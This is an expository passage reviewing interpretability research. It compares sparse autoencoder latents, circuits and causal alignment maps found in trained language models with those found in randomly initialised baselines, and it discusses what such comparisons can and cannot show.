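The structure that passes through a random network seems to be mainly token identity. Even a random network carries each word's fixed embedding forward, so an SAE can learn a latent for a single word. In layer 24 of the fully re-randomised Pythia-6.9b, one latent responded only to "vegetables" and scored 0.96. Of the 80 printed latents, the only one with a perfect score also came from a random network, and it responded to the ampersand.

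With fresh noise, two occurrences of "vegetables" receive unrelated vectors, so nothing the network computes can depend on which word was there. The judge still tries to match the words to the activations, so the design almost guarantees a score near chance. Such a score confirms that the scoring method does not give high scores to meaningless explanations, but it is weak evidence about what trained weights do with noise.

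Some structure survived in the noise condition. For both latents printed from layer 28, all five example passages come from the very start of a sequence. These latents probably respond to position, which noise embeddings leave intact. Their explanations instead mention function words and punctuation, and scored 0.51 and 0.44.

Fresh noise removes both a token's identity and the learned similarities between words. A cleaner control would give the trained model one fixed random vector per token, which removes the similarities but keeps the identity. The step-0 and fully re-randomised models already have fixed random embeddings, and their high scores show that consistent token identity is enough to produce such scores, at least in a random network.

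A fuzzing score measures only a small part of what a trained network can do with noise. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of a trained vision transformer while it processed 1.3 million images of pure noise. They then ran real photographs through the model. For many latents, the 16 photographs that activated the latent most strongly had closely related labels. For some latents, adding the latent's direction to the residual stream switched the model's answer to the matching label on 32 out of 32 unrelated photographs.

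The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Heap and colleagues judged each latent by its response to noise, whereas Suresh and colleagues used noise to find the latents and then judged them on real images. The second procedure can reveal directions that the trained weights favour regardless of the input. Repeating it on an untrained vision transformer would show how much of the agreement between labels comes from simple visual similarity, since photographs of the same thing often share colours and textures.

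### The effect of weight scale

On several measures, the re-randomised models resembled the trained model more than the step-0 model did. The difference was clearest in the L1 norm, the sum of all latent activations at a token. Heap and colleagues suggest that the scale of the weights is responsible, since only matched re-randomisation copies it from the trained model.

The L1 norm is especially sensitive to scale. If every vector in a layer becomes three times as long, an SAE can reconstruct the vectors just as accurately with activations three times as large. The L1 norm then triples, while the share of variance explained and the cosine between original and reconstruction stay the same. The printed examples give a rough idea of the sizes involved. In layer 4, the strongest activation of the one latent shown was 5.7 in the step-0 model and 22.1 in the fully re-randomised one.

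The scale of the weights can also affect what the vectors contain, because a random network with large weights dilutes token identity faster than one with small weights. But the fuzzing result seems to depend little on this scale, since all three random versions of the larger models scored well.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues had expected random networks to yield simpler latents, and they looked for a measure that would show it. For each latent, they took the passages that activated it most and added up its activation on every distinct token. If $p_v$ is the share of the total that falls on token $v$, the token entropy is

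$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

A latent that responds only to "vegetables" has an entropy of 0. One that responds equally to ten different tokens has an entropy of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ with natural logarithms. The paper probably rescales its values, because they all lie below 0.75 even for latents that respond to many tokens, so only comparisons between them are informative. The averages for the same 16 latents per condition are:

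| Version of Pythia-6.9b | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Step-0 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Re-randomised, trained embeddings kept | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Trained, with noise embeddings | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Only the trained model on real text shows a rise with depth, and the paper's plots of larger samples show the same pattern. Latents from the trained model's later layers respond to groups of tokens, while those from random networks still respond to only one or a few tokens.

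High entropy alone is not a sign of an abstract concept, since latents in the noise condition have it in every layer because they respond to many tokens indiscriminately. High entropy is more informative when combined with a high fuzzing score, and Heap and colleagues found this combination only in the trained model. One latent in layer 20 of that model had an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. Its explanation was parts of surnames, although the printed examples are more specific and all concern actresses.

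In the random networks, higher entropy generally went with lower scores. The trained model showed the same tendency more weakly, which may be why its later layers scored below the random ones. A latent that represents a broad concept is harder to describe than one that represents the ampersand, so the average fuzzing score can fall as latents become more interesting.

### Do random layers preserve sparse structure or create it?

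Multiplying sparse signals by a random matrix changes how they are mixed but keeps the signals themselves. Heap and colleagues used simulated data to test what happens when a nonlinear function is also applied. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and built each data vector from about five of them. They passed the vectors through an untrained two-layer MLP with ReLU and trained SAEs on both its inputs and its outputs. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian vectors that had the same mean and standard deviation but no sparse structure.

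On the inputs, the SAEs could explain the structured data with much sparser latents than they needed for the Gaussian data. On the outputs, most of that difference disappeared, apparently because the random MLP had made the Gaussian data sparser. GloVe word vectors also became easier to describe sparsely after passing through a random MLP.

Random layers therefore seem able to create sparse structure as well as preserve it. Some of the created structure may just be the direction that a ReLU layer adds to all its outputs, as in the untrained transformers that favour one token. The SAEs in this simulation had no $b_{\text{dec}}$ to absorb such a direction, but a single latent that is always active could absorb it instead.

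Heap and colleagues leave open which of the two effects matters more in their transformers. Preservation better explains the fuzzing scores. Structure that a layer creates from noise can help an SAE reconstruct the activations, but a latent scores well only if its activity correlates with words, and that correlation has to come from the input.

### One-layer models, chess and single-token latents

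Two earlier studies had found clear differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and on a version with random weights. The automated scores distinguished the two well. Many latents of the random model responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to scattered pieces of code or mathematical typesetting, and the researchers couldn't find a sensible description for them.

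This fits the larger gap in the smallest Pythia models. The number of latents may be one reason for that gap. The SAEs for Pythia-70m had 32,768 latents, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, so some tokens had to share a latent or go without one. The SAEs for Pythia-6.9b had about five latents per vocabulary token. However, the number of latents can't be the whole explanation, because Heap and colleagues also trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents on Pythia-1b, and these scored similarly to the full-sized ones.

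The other study, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in 2024, used transformers trained on chess games. SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from the trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language differs from chess because a word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

The scoring method may matter just as much. Karvonen and colleagues compared latents with known facts about the board, such as whether a knight is on a particular square. A single token in the game record seldom determines such a fact, which depends on the earlier moves as well. A latent that only recognises a token would therefore score poorly on this test, even though it would score well on fuzzing.

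Critics of the Pythia result make the related point that single-token latents inflate the scores of random networks, because "active on this word" is the easiest kind of explanation to write and check. The token entropies support this point, but it does not refute the result. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score does not show that an SAE has found anything beyond single tokens, and the objection helps explain why. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

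Some of the printed explanations don't match their examples, which raises a further doubt about the scores. In the fully re-randomised model, one latent is explained as responding to polite expressions of gratitude, with a score of 0.95, but all five printed examples contain the letters "cou", as in "couple". A step-0 latent with a score of 0.92 is explained as responding to past-tense verbs, but its examples are words like "Santorini". These latents may respond to several unrelated tokens, only one of which appears in the printed examples. If so, even a score above 0.9 does not guarantee that a latent stands for one thing.

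### Measures that separate trained from random networks

Tests from 2026 use evidence of learning other than the explanations. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a latent reappears when the SAE starts from different random weights. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and counted a latent as present in another SAE if the directions of the latent and any latent in that SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the standard set-up, about half the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth reappeared in at most 5%.

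On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share fell sharply over a wide range of cosine thresholds, although automated explanations could still score highly. Every token in a random network has a fixed embedding that each SAE could find, but these SAEs had only 16,384 latents for about 50,000 tokens. The stable share was likely low because each SAE may have learned a different selection or grouping of tokens. With many more latents, the test might separate the trained and random networks less clearly.

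Stability also depends on the type of SAE. On the trained GPT-2, one older type was far more stable than TopK, with 81% of latents reappearing almost everywhere, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Comparing a trained network with a random one is therefore fair only if both use the same type of SAE and the same settings.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, need no explanations and no text for their measure. It uses only the directions in $W_{\text{dec}}$. Each latent has a leverage $h_i$ between 0 and 1, which is high if the other latents' directions are poor substitutes for its own. For $F$ latents in $d$ dimensions, the leverages always add up to $d$, and the measure is

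$$R = \frac{d}{F(F-d)}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{F}\frac{1}{h_i} - F\Bigr).$$

$R$ equals 1 if all latents have the same leverage and grows as their leverages become more unequal. With four latents in two dimensions, leverages of 0.5 each give $R = 1$, while 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 give about 2.1.

Random directions give almost exactly 1, so a value near 1 is not evidence that training arranges features efficiently, although some researchers had read it that way. The 40 published decoder matrices that Borobia and colleagues examined had values from 1.006 to 1.202. When they trained SAEs on a randomly initialised copy of the small language model SmolLM2-135M, the values in all ten layers they compared were between 1.004 and 1.007. So fitting an SAE does not by itself produce much inequality. The two ranges overlap slightly, so a value such as 1.006 would be hard to interpret without a matching random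 network.

Learned structure also shows up without an SAE. In the coordinate search of *The Signs Were Always There*, trained models scored well above random ones. In two of the three random models, none of the 175 cases reached the threshold, while in the third, 11 did. An unsupervised search in that third model found one apparent feature, which responded to the unrelated tokens "widely", "itched" and "installed".

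### Randomising the autoencoder instead of the network

A random network shows what an SAE finds when the model has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the SAE itself has to learn, by using trained language models and restricting the SAE. One baseline freezes the decoder directions at random values, another freezes the encoder weights, and a third lets each decoder direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction is at least 0.8.

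In the paper's main comparison, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a concept with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model's output. The paper concludes that current tests are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The third baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction $r$ that starts perpendicular to some feature $f$ can move to $0.8r + 0.6f$ without breaking the rule, which gives it a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. For comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The SAE can therefore learn a good deal under this restriction, and its encoder is free to learn as well.

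With completely frozen decoder directions, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and one type of SAE explained 0.58 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the unrestricted version. The single-latent test was the only one where scores hardly dropped. It picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many candidates, some will match a concept by chance.

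Random dictionaries do worse on tasks that offer less room for such selection. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matches equivalent terms by the latents they activate, giving rare latents more weight. On one biomedical task, the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the correct match always comes first, was 0.815 with SAE latents, 0.736 with the model's plain activations, without an encoder, and 0.711 with a random encoder of the same width as the SAE. The random encoder did not fully match the SAE's sparsity, because its average number of active latents was nearly the same but its median was much lower.

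*SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE latents to check predictions about clinical trials, likewise found the latents much more interpretable than the same number of random directions. Both comparisons used trained language models, so they show that learned latents describe a trained model better than random directions do. Neither shows how well SAE latents from an untrained model would perform on the same tasks.

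## Circuits and causal explanations found in random networks

Because probes can find information that a network never uses, researchers also test explanations by changing the activations and checking whether the network responds as the proposed mechanism predicts. If they search flexibly enough, they can find changes that pass this test even in a random network, which they would not expect to respond as predicted.

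### Circuits and interchange interventions

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that leads from the inputs to the output. To test a circuit, researchers remove the rest of the network, or replace its activations with ones from a different input, and check whether the circuit still gives the same answers as the full network.

An interchange intervention tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers run the network on two inputs, the base and the source, then repeat the base run with one activation copied from the source run. If that activation stores one of the algorithm's variables, the network's answer should change exactly as the algorithm's answer does when that variable is copied in the same way.

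For example, this network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs $a$ and $b$ is 1:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a+b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The network outputs 1 if $y$ is above 0.5. A proposed algorithm computes "a or b" and "a and b", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Suppose $h_2$ stores "a and b". With the base (1, 0), $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$, so the network outputs 1. Copying $h_2 = 1$ from the source (1, 1) gives $y = 1 - 2 = -1$, which changes the output to 0. The algorithm also outputs 0, because its "a and b" is now true.

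Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap. Here they agree on all 16 pairs, so the IIA is 1. If we had assigned "a and b" to $h_1$ instead, they would agree on only 6 pairs, and the IIA would be 0.375.

### Many explanations of one small network

Many different explanations of the same network can get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on XOR and tested every possible circuit in it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's units could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways. They also tested two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to assign the algorithms' variables to neurons with an IIA of 1, including some for each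 algorithm.

The numbers are large partly because a unit can have a different activation for each of the four inputs. A threshold between "0" and "1" can then go in three places, and each turns the unit into a different logic gate. These choices multiply across units. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

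Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in randomly initialised networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so the ambiguity doesn't require training. In both random and trained networks, a perfect score doesn't establish that an explanation is the mechanism. But because these random networks did compute the gate, the result doesn't show that circuit analysis finds XOR in a network that can't compute it.

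### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

Nobody can test every circuit in larger models. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compares published circuits with random circuits from the same trained model, so its null hypotheses involve no random weights.

They tested six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit was known. The other four came from trained models:

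- The induction circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.
- The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- The greater-than circuit completes a year so that a war ends after it began.
- The indirect object circuit predicts "Mary" after a sentence in which Mary and John go for a walk and John gives an apple to someone.

Three strict tests checked for equivalence (the circuit and the full model outperform each other equally often), independence (removing the circuit leaves performance unrelated to the original model's), and minimality (every connection in the circuit matters).

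| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |

The null hypothesis in these tests is that the circuit is good, so a circuit passes if the test finds no flaw. A small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often bad circuits pass the equivalence and independence tests.

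A circuit passes a looser test if it reproduces the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a significance threshold of 0.05, it has to beat 96 of them. The greater-than and indirect object circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% as large as the whole model. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits 30% as large as the model. All four are therefore far from arbitrary parts of the network, although about half the connections in the greater-than circuit could be removed without making it less faithful.

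This comparison can't show whether training created the circuit. It also somewhat favors the published circuits, because researchers searched for those but drew the comparison circuits at random. A search in an untrained network would probably also find a circuit that reproduces that network's output better than random draws do. A stricter null would repeat the whole search on many random networks, as in the significance test for probes.

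### Matching an algorithm to a random language model

In a large network, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations $h$ into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\bigl(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\bigr).$$

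Training adjusts $\phi$, but not the network's own weights, until the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. In the original method, by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, $\phi$ is linear and can do little more than rotate the axes.

For the language-model experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let $\phi$ be a neural network with up to eight layers. They used the indirect object task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other person's name. Copying the variable from a sentence that names the giver in the other position should switch the model's answer. Guessing between the two names would be right half the time.

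The flexible maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models, which can't do the task. The two smallest models never learned the task, and they were harder to align after full training than at random initialisation. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but the eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every checkpoint, including step 0, before any training.

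With a linear map, IIA came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did. Non-linear maps with one or two layers reached 100% only once the model was partly trained.

In a separate experiment, the flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy on small untrained networks in a task about whether pairs of vectors were equal, where guessing gives about 50%. But even a non-linear map failed on one of five differently seeded versions of the largest Pythia model. Sutter and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor training of the map.

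### How the map can supply the answer

Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can align any algorithm perfectly with any network that solves the task. Two of the assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, at every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.

The proof shows how the map $\phi$ can produce the perfect score. After a swap, the untouched coordinates can still identify the base input, and the swapped ones carry the variable from the source. Together they determine the algorithm's answer, and $\phi^{-1}$ can then return any activation vector that makes the later layers give that answer. The map thus supplies the answer much like a lookup table, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output.

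Untrained transformers almost certainly keep their inputs distinct, as the paper also proves, but the theorem does not cover them because they don't solve the task. The 100% is therefore an experimental result.

In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the map's training data. When the test used only new names, even a complex map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one fairly well. So the map for the random model had probably learned to produce particular names.

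Sutter and colleagues also tested networks with a known mechanism. The task was to decide whether "A and B" or "B and C" is true, where A, B and C are each a statement that two vectors are equal. One algorithm computes both "and" statements and checks whether either is true. The other computes "A or C" and checks whether B is also true. They trained a separate network to follow each algorithm. In the network trained on the first algorithm, linear maps gave a perfect IIA for the right algorithm and about 0.75 for the wrong one. In the other network, they gave about 0.65 for the wrong algorithm. With flexible maps, the right and wrong algorithms scored almost the same.

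These results are evidence against using such flexible maps, but not against interchange interventions in general. With a linear map, the same method could distinguish the two algorithms, and its results on the language model depended on training.

Even a linear map can give false positives, however. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which causal methods sometimes scored above chance on random networks. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can also combine causally unrelated features so that they imitate the proposed variable. More expressive maps make this more likely. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But a linear map can miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, and there is no agreed rule for how flexible the map should be.

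### The reply from defenders of causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, the theory behind these methods, treats an algorithm as an explanation of a network if interventions on the two have matching effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that, with no limits on how the two are translated into each other, every network implements every algorithm under minimal conditions. It relates this to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which made it seem trivially easy for a physical system to implement a computation. Many had expected causal requirements to block such arguments, but they aren't enough by themselves, so a defence of the theory must also limit the translation.

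Another reply is pragmatic. Critics had objected that alignment maps can work by activating normally dormant pathways. As Méloux and colleagues report, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues answered that the resulting explanations still predict a model's behaviour and let people control it. That may be enough for someone who wants to steer a model.

But prediction and control are weak evidence of a mechanism if the test inputs are too similar to the map's training data. The maps for random Pythia models could also predict and control the output, as long as the names were in the maps' training data. The pragmatic standard is more convincing if it requires success on new names, a test that the trained model passed and the random one failed.

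### What random layers can really compute

An algorithm found in a random network can be real rather than an artifact of the fitting method. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the layers of two-layer transformers at their random initial weights and trained only the token and position embeddings and the unembedding matrix.

The four tasks were adding two numbers modulo 199, recalling the value paired with a marker earlier in the sequence, adding two ten-digit numbers, and deciding whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. The table shows median accuracy on test data.

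| Task | Embeddings and unembedding trained, width 1,024 | Embeddings and unembedding trained, width 16 | Only unembedding trained, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Recall | 100% | 7.5% | 17.7% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 27.3% |
| Bracket matching | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

Training only the unembedding, which is similar to training a linear probe on a random network, did not give perfect accuracy on any task. The input embeddings had to be trained too. Zhong and Andreas explain the success as "subspace selection", in which the trained embeddings confine the activations to a few directions where the random layers already perform the right computation. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 64% of the variance after the first layer, compared with 22% in a fully trained model. A wide network offers more directions to choose from,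 which may be why width mattered so much.

Some of the internal patterns also looked learned. In the recall task, the attention resembled that of induction heads, which fully trained models use to find an earlier occurrence of a token. Such a pattern is therefore not proof that training shaped the attention layers, but this result does not invalidate the methods for finding mechanisms.

Random transformers performed much worse than fully trained ones on some tasks. On a task of memorising arbitrary associations, a random transformer got 4.5% right, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained one. On simple children's stories, a random model of width 512 predicted text only about as well as a fully trained model of width 32.

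Both this study and the one on alignment maps fitted something to a random network and reached 100%, but the fitted parts differ in what they could do alone. A token's embedding doesn't depend on the other tokens, so it can't add two numbers, and the frozen layers have to combine them. In bracket matching, accuracy stayed at 100% even when the position vectors were frozen too. The vocabulary there has only four tokens, so training could adjust $2 \times 4 \times 1{,}024 = 8{,}192$ numbers. An alignment map, by contrast, receives activations that may already contain information from the whole sentence, and a flexible map can work out the answer from them.

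Accuracy on new combinations of familiar tokens does not distinguish the two cases. The random transformers added pairs of numbers they had not seen in training, and the alignment maps also handled new sentences with familiar names. A better check is whether the fitted part could solve the task if the network only passed its input along. If it could, the explanation may come from the fitting. Otherwise, the random network is contributing some of the computation, though perhaps only with inputs chosen to bring it out.
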